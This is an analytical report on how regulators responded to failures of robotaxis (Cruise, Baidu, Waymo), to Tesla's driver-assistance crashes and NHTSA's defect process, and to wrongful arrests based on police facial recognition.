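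The misrepresentation finding probably justifies the breadth of the order better than the crash does. A regulator relies on robotaxi companies for much of its evidence about their vehicles. Ten reports of minor scrapes are good evidence of a safe service only if the company reports everything, including the worst seconds. Once the DMV concluded that Cruise had withheld something important, it had to trust all of Cruise's earlier reports less. A lenient response would also have shown other companies that they could benefit from concealing information.

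Cruise called the crash an "extremely rare event", and a human driver had caused the first impact. The DMV could have required only new software that keeps a car still when someone may be underneath it. That would have dealt with the manoeuvre, but the DMV would have been relying on Cruise's word that the fix worked.

The order took 22 days, during which the cars kept driving. Cruise caused some of that delay if it withheld the crucial facts. In a memo of 16 October, the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had raised concerns about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

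Others thought regulators had acted too late. San Francisco's city attorney had already asked the utilities commission to reconsider the August expansion. The Teamsters, a union that campaigned against driverless vehicles over jobs and safety, called the suspension "too little too late" and said regulators should establish that such cars are safe before the public encounters them. Like the earthquake experts in Birkland's research, these critics were organised before the event and had demands ready.

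Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every state. GM ended the robotaxi programme more than a year later, in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension must have made that decision easier, but California never ordered Cruise to close and had left it a way to resume driverless operations.

The suspension looks proportionate given what the DMV knew. It affected only Cruise, the company whose conduct was in question, and let testing continue with a human in the car. But the DMV's statement didn't estimate how many crashes human drivers would cause in place of Cruise's cars. With that estimate, outsiders could have judged whether a suspension of a few months was better than one of a few weeks.

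### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Local police said a system fault was the likely cause. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck in fast-moving traffic, and compares the outage with a less dramatic one among Waymo's cars in San Francisco the previous December.

Robotaxis that share software or a network can all fail at once, unlike human drivers, who make mistakes one at a time. A fleet's injury rate per mile does little to predict such a failure. The damage may also grow faster than the fleet, since 100 stalled cars are a nuisance in a large city but 10,000 could block ambulances.

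In April, three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxi projects and told local governments to carry out safety reviews. They also froze new permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. No company could add robotaxis, start a new test project or enter a new city. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped while the authorities investigated. Pony AI and WeRide, competitors that had nothing to do with the outage, said their existing services were running normally.

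By July some cities were issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

The freeze held back companies whose cars had not failed, but nobody outside Baidu knew the cause in April, and other fleets might have had the same weakness. A freeze on growth also does much less harm than a shutdown. The hypothetical service in the robotaxi table drives 10 million miles a month and has two fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If it would otherwise have grown by 10% a month, a three-month freeze would remove about 6.4 million miles of robotaxi driving, leading to about 13 additional injury crashes if human drivers took over those miles. A complete stop over the same period would remove about 36 million miles and lead to about 73 additional crashes.

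But the freeze did not affect cars already on the road. Baidu's service operated in more than a dozen cities, and Bloomberg's sources mentioned a suspension only in Wuhan. Officials may have had good technical reasons to think the problem was local, but they did not explain the decision publicly. On the available facts, the freeze was too broad because it covered companies that had not failed, and the suspension of Baidu's service may have been too narrow.

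It is also hard to tell how much safety motivated the regulators. In late 2024 they had already frozen approvals for several months after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. Bloomberg reported that the government was again weighing public anger over job losses against its wish to lead the industry. Permits resumed after a few months and a safety review. That is consistent with a genuine precaution, but a government that mainly wanted to calm the public could also have relaxed the freeze by then.

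### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. One passenger posted that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

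Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed a software recall with NHTSA covering 3,871 vehicles (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It began returning to freeways on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

The fix did not work. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The restriction applies to both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's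 *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The cars could still drive on city streets.

The order has no end date, but the DMV will lift it once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards. It therefore works more like a freeze than the ban described in headlines. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and it chose to suspend them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. The pause was still in force on 20 November (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*).

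Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. That is a fair point about how serious the incidents were, but a weak objection to the order. A car that drives into a closed lane where people are working on foot is a near miss, and waiting for an injury before acting would expose construction workers to harm just to learn how large the risk is. To calculate a failure rate, the DMV would need to know how many closures Waymo's cars had handled correctly, and its public statement did not include that number.

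Repetition matters more here than the number of cars. After the May incidents, it was reasonable to expect a software update to solve the problem. When cars made the same mistake about three months after returning, the DMV had good reason to doubt both the update and Waymo's tests of it. Calling the July return reckless for that reason alone would be hindsight, but the return would have been premature if nobody had tested the new software on a wide range of real or realistic closures. The November order at least requires Waymo to show that a fix works before its cars return.

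The order is also the narrowest of the four, because the DMV restricted only the type of road where the fault had appeared. Sierra Daily News reports that California's updated rules for autonomous vehicles mention permit restrictions as well as suspension. If a tenth of the hypothetical service's miles are on freeways, closing freeways to it adds two injury crashes a month because people drive those miles instead, while a full pause adds 20. The restriction is then worthwhile if it prevents more than two injury crashes a month in construction zones.

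The order came almost six months after the incidents of 18 May, although Waymo's cars were off the freeways for more than two of those months. Most coverage counts only the six days from 5 November to the order. The DMV was also slow to tell the public. The order took effect on 11 November, but the public learned of it only on 17 November, when a newspaper reported it.

### Why a good average did not settle the matter

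Waymo has the strongest safety record of the four companies. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to company figures in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo says that over that distance its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse.

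These numbers are a strong argument against taking Waymo off the road altogether. They cover far more miles than Uber had driven when its car killed someone, which makes them easier to interpret than that single death.

But an average over all roads can hide a serious problem on a few of them. Suppose one in every thousand miles driven is in a construction zone, and Waymo's cars cause 50 times as many injury crashes there as human drivers do. If they cause 87% fewer everywhere else, the overall figure would still be 82% fewer, assuming human drivers are equally safe inside and outside the zones. The published average doesn't rule this out, though it also gives no reason to think the true number is anywhere near 50.

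The total also includes only about six months of public freeway service, from November 2025 to the May pause, and ends before the July return. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from older miles. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers to expand.

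Reimer's higher bar is a prediction about what the public will accept, not the point at which robotaxis start saving lives. If a service halves injuries, keeping it off the road until it can cut them by 90% means more injuries in the meantime. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a better argument for looking beyond average safety. When an airliner crashes, investigators find out what went wrong and someone fixes it, even though flying is safer than driving.

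That is a good reason to investigate every serious robotaxi failure, however safe the fleet is overall. It is a weaker reason to stop the fleet during the investigation, because a shutdown can do harm. In Waymo's case, the DMV could avoid most of this conflict because the fault had a clear location. In Wuhan, the fault had no clear location, or at least the authorities had not announced one.

### What the state ordered and what the company chose

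People often speak of regulators shutting down Uber, Cruise or Waymo, but the official orders were narrower than what happened on the road.

| Case | State's order | Company's own step | Time to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Arizona suspended Uber's testing in the state | Stopped testing in all cities the next day | 8 days |
| Cruise, 2023 | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Stopped driverless service nationwide | 22 days |
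| Baidu, 2026 | China froze new permits for all companies and suspended Baidu's Wuhan service | No wider halt reported | Within about 4 weeks |
| Waymo, 2026 | California closed its freeways to Waymo's driverless cars | Stopped freeway rides in all markets | 6 days after the November incidents |

The American companies had good reasons to halt more widely than the states required. A fault in shared software also affects cars outside California, and a second crash in Texas or Arizona, after a known failure, would do a company serious harm in court and in the press. A voluntary halt may also persuade other regulators to leave a company alone. The losses from the wider halts therefore can't be blamed entirely on the government that issued the order, although a company may stop early because it expects an order.

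The orders were necessary because a company that stops voluntarily can also restart when it likes, as Waymo did in July with a fix that failed. An order takes the decision to restart away from the company, which loses money every day its cars are parked. Orders worked least well in Arizona, where the state could stop Uber but had no procedure for examining the next company's plans.

Regulators can also use these powers more easily on a company's own fleet than on cars that belong to the public. If a regulator suspends a robotaxi permit, one company parks its cars. Tesla's driver assistance runs in cars that customers have bought, and no state issues a permit that it could suspend to stop them all.

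## Why did repeated driver-assistance crashes bring slower and milder action?

Tesla sells two kinds of driver assistance. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and responds to traffic lights, but despite its name, a human has to supervise it at all times. In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot died in Florida when his car hit a truck crossing the highway, the first known American death of this kind. Tesla did not recall Autopilot for its weak safeguards against driver inattention until December 2023, more than seven and a half years later, and the feature remained available after the recall.

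### How the US defect process works

An American carmaker needs no federal permit to sell a new driver-assistance feature. It certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can intervene later if it finds a defect that makes them unreasonably dangerous. Tesla certified its Cybercabs this way, though they have no steering wheel or pedals, and put them into commercial service in Austin in September 2026. NHTSA began auditing the certification the day the service started, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In Europe, an authority has to approve driver-assistance systems before they can be sold. The Dutch regulator was still reviewing Tesla's FSD in the spring of 2026, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

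NHTSA investigates in stages. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators gather complaints and company data to see whether there may be a defect. If they suspect one, they move to an engineering analysis, in which they test vehicles and study crashes more closely. The company can file a recall at any point by reporting a safety defect and offering owners a free remedy. If NHTSA finds a defect and the company does not issue a recall, a panel considers whether to force one, as E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* explains. NHTSA uses a recall query to check whether a remedy has worked.

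| Step in the Autopilot case | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First preliminary evaluation | June 2016 to January 2017 | 7 months |
| No formal defect investigation | January 2017 to August 2021 | 4 years 7 months |
| Second preliminary evaluation | August 2021 to June 2022 | 10 months |
| Engineering analysis | June 2022 to April 2024 | 22 months |
| Recall | Filed December 2023 | 18 months into the engineering analysis |
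| Recall query | Opened April 2024 | Over 31 months, apparently with no published finding |

The longest delay came before the second investigation began. NHTSA had closed the first one without finding a defect. But later in 2017 the NTSB, which had investigated the same Florida crash, recommended that carmakers find better ways to detect whether a driver is paying attention. Weak attention checks were central to the defect that Tesla reported six years later.

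NHTSA opened the second investigation after Teslas had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. Fortune (2021) reported 12 such crashes, and InsideEVs reported that the investigation covered 765,000 cars. The process moved much faster at the end. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) records that the agency began discussing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall eight weeks later.

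### What investigators found in 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the engineering analysis started with 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. For 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators examined video, data logs and the cars' event recorders. For the other 510, which Tesla had reported over the following year, they relied mainly on the company's descriptions, with video and logs for some.

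The investigators set aside 489 crashes because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash fell outside the investigation. Crashes outside the investigation included 75 that involved a beta version of FSD. That left 467 crashes. In 145 of these, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111 the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident. In the other 211, the car hit a vehicle, person or object in front of it. NHTSA attributes 14 deaths and 49 injuries to these frontal crashes, 13 of which were fatal. All 49 injuries come from the 143 frontal crashes that investigators studied in detail, so the true number of injuries is probably higher.

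The best evidence of a defect is how much time drivers had to react. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. At 60 mph, a car travels 440 feet in that time. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers had still satisfied Tesla's attention checks. In North Carolina in March 2023, a Tesla traveling at highway speed hit and seriously injured a minor who was getting off a school bus, although an attentive driver could have seen both the bus and the minor.

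NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with few limits on how drivers could use the system. When a driver corrected the steering by hand, Autopilot's steering switched off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed.

This is strong evidence that Autopilot's design let people stop watching the road, but it doesn't show that Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented. Investigators studied crashes, not the trips that ended without one, and drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones.

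### A recall that left Autopilot on

The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, which Tesla fixed with a software update. The update made alerts larger in two models, monitored drivers more closely just after they turned on Autopilot, and applied stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that made it harder to switch off Autopilot's steering by accident. By January 2026, about 99% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

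That figure measures installation, not effect. NHTSA had enough doubt about the effect to open a recall query on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 new crashes of the same three types and the results of early tests. When the cabin camera was covered, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The optional steering setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also released related fixes, including one for skidding on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

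The count of 20 crashes after the recall is hard to interpret. Investigators had counted 216 crashes of these types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is between four and five a month, which looks like a fall of three quarters. But the 20 include only crashes of cars that already had the update, some reports may have arrived later, and owners may have used Autopilot less. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and off, which would help show whether the recall worked. The agency does not appear to have published a finding, so outsiders still cannot tell.

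### FSD under investigation

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it knew of nine, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FSD relies only on cameras, and in the crashes investigators reviewed, it either failed to detect that glare or dust had impaired the cameras or warned the driver only just before impact. In the one fatal crash, in Rimrock, Arizona, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car after an earlier collision. CBT News reported that the Tesla's driver, who had struggled with sun glare, had not faced charges.

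That crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, and the next day began working on an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026, covering 3,203,754 cars according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

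A separate investigation began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, in which FSD reportedly ran red lights, moved into oncoming lanes or broke other traffic rules. Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA's work with the state police indicated that the fault might be repeatable. NHTSA soon learned of more cases, and Stocktwits' *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens* reported 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media.

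NHTSA does not treat every complaint as a serious danger. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move their cars by phone, having found about 100 crashes but no injuries (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). In July it closed a preliminary evaluation, begun in 2022, of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Both cases ended reasonably, but four years is a long time for drivers to wait to learn whether their brakes are safe.

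### Crash reports that the public cannot read

Since 2021 carmakers have had to report a crash to NHTSA if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact and someone was injured or killed or a vehicle was towed. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla withholds the crash description in 99.9% of them as confidential business information, along with the software version. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no descriptions. Lambert concedes that Tesla's large share does not necessarily mean its systems are worse, since its customers probably drive the most miles with such features on.

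Redaction helps explain why the public rarely pressed NHTSA to act faster, but not why the agency itself was slow, since it can read the full reports. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Local media covered the death widely as a case of a driver losing control. By matching dates and places, Lambert discovered that Tesla's federal report listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). In November Hill and Parkinson described further matches (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, but outsiders cannot check without the redacted descriptions.

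Even NHTSA's information has gaps. In August 2025 it began an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. In the visibility investigation, the agency concluded that limits in Tesla's data could have led the company to report too few crashes.

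### What the courts did

In April 2019, during the long gap between NHTSA's investigations, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

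In July 2026, while Tesla's appeal was pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. With that limit, Tesla would owe roughly $170 million. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, summarises their argument that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

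The courts were no faster than the regulator, since the verdict came more than six years after the crash. But a large award can give a company a reason to change even when no agency orders it to. A California judge also ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a CNBC story cited by Senator Markey's office in a 2026 letter.

### Which explanations fit the record?

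The usual explanation is that the driver is legally responsible, a principle NHTSA repeats in its own documents. This principle makes the agency's task harder. If a robotaxi runs a red light, the company's software has failed, but if a supervised Tesla runs one, investigators have to ask whether the driver had enough warning and whether the design encouraged inattention. To answer those questions for Autopilot, investigators needed crash reconstructions, studies of human behaviour and comparisons with other carmakers.

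Still, drivers' responsibility slowed the agency but didn't prevent it from acting. The agency concluded in 2024 that drivers' misuse was foreseeable and that Autopilot did too little to prevent it, and the Miami jury blamed both the driver and the company. The Uber crash in Tempe also fits this explanation poorly, because Arizona acted within days even though that car had a human supervisor too.

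A permit requirement puts the burden of proof on the company. After California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise had to satisfy the state that its cars were safe. Tesla needed no permit, so it could keep selling Autopilot while NHTSA spent 28 months building a case that it was not safe enough. Of all the explanations, this one best accounts for the pace of action after the second investigation started. But the lack of a permit requirement cannot be the whole answer, because Arizona did not require a permit for Uber's supervised tests either.

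It does not explain the four and a half years before that. Crashes scattered across the country over several years are easy to treat as unrelated accidents. The 2021 investigation began with an obvious cluster, in which the cars kept hitting fire engines and police cars. The crashes in Joppa also pointed to a fault at one intersection. In both cases the pattern seems to have mattered more than the number of victims.

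Software updates help explain why the response was mild. A recall done by software update costs little and needs no visit to a garage, so it is easy for a company to accept and for an agency to settle for. Updates also let Tesla change a system while investigators were still studying it. In 2021 Tesla sent out an update that improved emergency vehicle detection, and NHTSA asked why it had not filed a recall. But cheap fixes should have made action faster, so they are a poor explanation for the delay.

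There is less evidence that regulators held back because owners like the feature. Suspending Uber's tests took nothing from customers, but turning Autopilot off would have removed a feature from about two million owners. This concern does not appear in NHTSA's documents, though it probably would not appear there even if it had mattered. Turning Autopilot off was technically possible, because the recall itself added a way to lock inattentive drivers out of it for a week.

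### Would a ban have saved lives?

Missing exposure data make that question very hard to answer. The crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mostly those that set off an airbag or similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If two fleets drive the same distance and each has 100 police-reported crashes, a fleet that counts only crashes with airbag deployments will report about 18 and look 82% safer. Comparisons across different roads can also mislead, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and Tesla designed Autopilot mainly for highways.

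The 14 deaths in the frontal crashes do not show whether Autopilot was safer than human driving. At the average American rate of a little under 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 14 deaths would occur in about 1.2 billion miles. If the fairer comparison is with new cars on highways, and their rate is, say, 0.4, the distance rises to 3.5 billion miles. If people had driven 2 billion miles on Autopilot in those years, it would look safer than the average driver but more dangerous than people driving new cars on highways. The count also excludes fatal crashes for which investigators had too little data.

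Defenders of NHTSA can therefore say that it had no sound basis for a ban, and that a ban would have led to more deaths if the feature turned out to prevent crashes. They can also point out that NHTSA required crash reports, investigated Tesla repeatedly and obtained a recall of nearly every Tesla on American roads.

NHTSA cannot rely on this defence for long, because it has the legal power to demand the missing mileage data. It asked Tesla for Autopilot's mileage in May 2024 and for monthly totals in each driving mode, including FSD, in July 2026. The second request is in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which warns of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential, so the public may never see them.

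Better attention checks also required far less evidence than a ban, because they would have left the feature in place and could have helped whether or not Autopilot was safer than human drivers. The NTSB had recommended work on them in 2017, other carmakers showed that stronger ones were practical, and Tesla could install changes remotely. NHTSA's refusal to ban Autopilot was defensible given what it knew, but its failure to press for better attention checks between 2017 and 2021 was an underreaction.

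## How did facial recognition come to be banned in some places and spread in others?

No American agency oversees police use of facial recognition the way NHTSA oversees cars. City councils, police chiefs, state legislatures and judges make the rules, so a search that is illegal in one city may be routine in the next. By April 2026, more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions had banned police from using the technology, according to Yu and Wessler in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of the technology and represents people police have wrongly arrested.

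Bans on facial recognition do not closely match its known failures. San Francisco banned the technology before any wrongful arrest based on it was publicly known, while Detroit still allows it after three known cases.

### How a face search leads to an arrest

Police start with a probe image, usually a still from a security camera. Software compares the face with a database of photos, such as mugshots, and returns a ranked list of the people who look most similar. An analyst may pick one of them and send the name to a detective as a lead. The detective may then show the person's photo to a witness, ask a judge for a warrant and make an arrest.

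The software ranks people by likeness, so it can return a convincing candidate even when the culprit's photo is not in the database. Suppose police run 200 searches, and the database includes the culprit in half of them. The software finds the right person in 95 of those 100 cases. In the other 100, every candidate is innocent, but analysts send detectives a lookalike in 30. Of the detectives' 125 leads, 30 (24%) are wrong. If the software had found the culprit in all of the first 100 cases, 23% of the leads would still be wrong. Better software would help much more if it also scored lookalikes low enough for analysts to reject them.

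### San Francisco acts first

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban the police and other city departments from using facial recognition. The incident that started the debate involved a different technology, an automated licence-plate reader, which had mistaken Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen car. Six police officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The city spent $500,000 to settle lawsuits over her detention. Officials came to see the plate reader's mistake as part of a wider danger from surveillance.

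A proposal for San Francisco's ban was ready, as one would expect from Kingdon's theory. An ACLU lawyer helped draft the ordinance, and 25 advocacy groups wrote in support. The month before it passed, a New York student sued Apple, claiming that the company's software had falsely linked him to thefts from its stores, but the ban did not cover private companies.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors declared in its ordinance, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), that facial recognition's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", but its findings do not estimate the danger or the benefits. The only opponent, Catherine Stefani, said that amendments had not settled her concerns about public safety, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019).

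Under the ban, the district attorney and the sheriff could still exempt an investigation by certifying in writing that they needed the technology. Departments could also use results they received without asking, as long as they disclosed them in an annual report. The first version went too far by outlawing possession of any device with built-in facial recognition. Seven months later the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to amend it. *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019) lets departments keep such devices if they need them for other purposes and don't use the facial recognition.

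The ordinance also required departments to get approval for other surveillance tools, but this requirement has worked less well. The City and County of San Francisco's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found that 31 technologies already in use in 2019 still had no approved plan. A flat ban is much easier to administer than case-by-case approval, which may be part of its appeal to a city government.

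Whether the ban was an overreaction depends on how many crimes the searches would have solved, and the supervisors had no figures on that. The ban is more defensible because they could easily reverse it if good evidence emerged. But a temporary freeze tied to a trial or study would have given the city the same protection and a way to obtain that evidence.

### The companies' moratoria

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or ruled out sales of facial recognition to American police. They acted after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, though the technology played no part in the crime. The murder and the protests that followed drew attention to how police treated Black people, and so to evidence about facial recognition that had been public for two years.

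*A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures* (Wen and Holweg, 2023) describes tests in which facial recognition software made more mistakes on some groups than on others. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2018 that IBM's software made mistakes on more than 34% of darker-skinned women, while error rates for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%. That study tested how well software could identify a person's gender, not whether it could find a suspect in a database. The ACLU ran a more relevant test the same year, in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with criminals. Nearly 40% of those members were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. In January 2019 the MIT researchers extended their study to Amazon's software and found that it was worse than its competitors at identifying the gender of women and darker-skinned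 people. Amazon replied that the people who tested its software had not used it properly.

Wen and Holweg used 166 media reports and 48 company documents to compare how four companies responded. They call Amazon's response "deflection", because Amazon blamed customers and researchers for misusing its product. IBM chose "improvement" and built a more diverse set of a million training photos. This started a new controversy when reporters discovered that IBM had taken the photos from Flickr without users' consent. Microsoft sought "validation" by asking for government regulation and hiring outside auditors. Google's approach was "pre-emption", as it had announced in December 2018 that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions.

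In 2020, IBM left the facial recognition business. Amazon paused police use for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely, while Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law governing the technology.

Public criticism seems to have done the companies little financial harm. Wen and Holweg looked at share prices and the tone of news coverage for four weeks before and after the first critical report on each company, and found short swings but no significant long-term effect. This is weak evidence about whether such criticism can hurt a company, because Amazon's facial recognition product earned only about $3 million of its $25.7 billion in cloud revenue in 2018, so investors had little reason to care. The study also can't show what the June 2020 moratoria cost the companies, because it measured only reactions to the first criticism.

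The moratoria may not have prevented many searches either. Detroit's police, for example, had bought their software from DataWorks Plus, a specialist supplier, so the three companies' decisions did not affect them.

### The wrongful arrests

Later that month, a wrongful arrest became widely known for the first time. In January 2020 Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams for a 2018 theft from a Shinola store. A face search had suggested him as a possible match. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, police then showed six photos to a Shinola employee who had not been present at the theft, and the employee picked Williams. Police in New Jersey had already wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019, three months before San Francisco's ban, and Detroit police had wrongly arrested Michael Oliver that July.

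Yu and Wessler listed 14 known cases in April 2026. In June, ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* mentioned another case, that of a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail after a false match in Jacksonville and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. The April list also omits the reported cases of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky and of Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days, according to the AI Incident Database. These three cases bring the total to at least 17.

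| Person | Arrest | What police overlooked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Detroit, January 2020 | The person who picked his photo had not seen the theft | $300,000 and new police rules in 2024 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants, June 2021 | She had never been to Maryland | ACLU letters seeking reforms, April 2026 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, November 2022 | He lived far from the crime | $200,000 settlement |
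| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant | New police procedures, August 2023 |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Kentucky, 2024 | He was not at the bank | Judge let his lawsuit proceed, November 2026 |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, on a North Dakota warrant, July 2025 | She lived far from the crime | $10 million lawsuit |

The true number is probably higher. A *Washington Post* investigation in 2024, summarised by the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of people after a face match but seldom disclosed it. People who never learn of the search cannot challenge it. No national count exists of searches or of the arrests that follow them, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

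The circumstances of the arrests are more informative than their number. In at least seven cases, police followed a face match with a photo lineup, and the witness picked the wrong person. In others, an officer compared two photos and thought they looked alike. Police repeatedly ignored obvious evidence that they had the wrong person. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

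In the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail, one face search came to look like several pieces of evidence. A bank investigator sent a suspect's picture to a national mailing list, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first case. As in an informational cascade, all three counties relied on one guess, and officers who compared the photos themselves were looking at someone software had picked because she resembled the suspect.

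### Why "only a lead" was not enough

Many police departments already tell officers that a match is only a lead. Osorio was arrested despite such a policy in Florence, Kentucky, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits. The risk of being sued personally gives police a reason to follow the policy.

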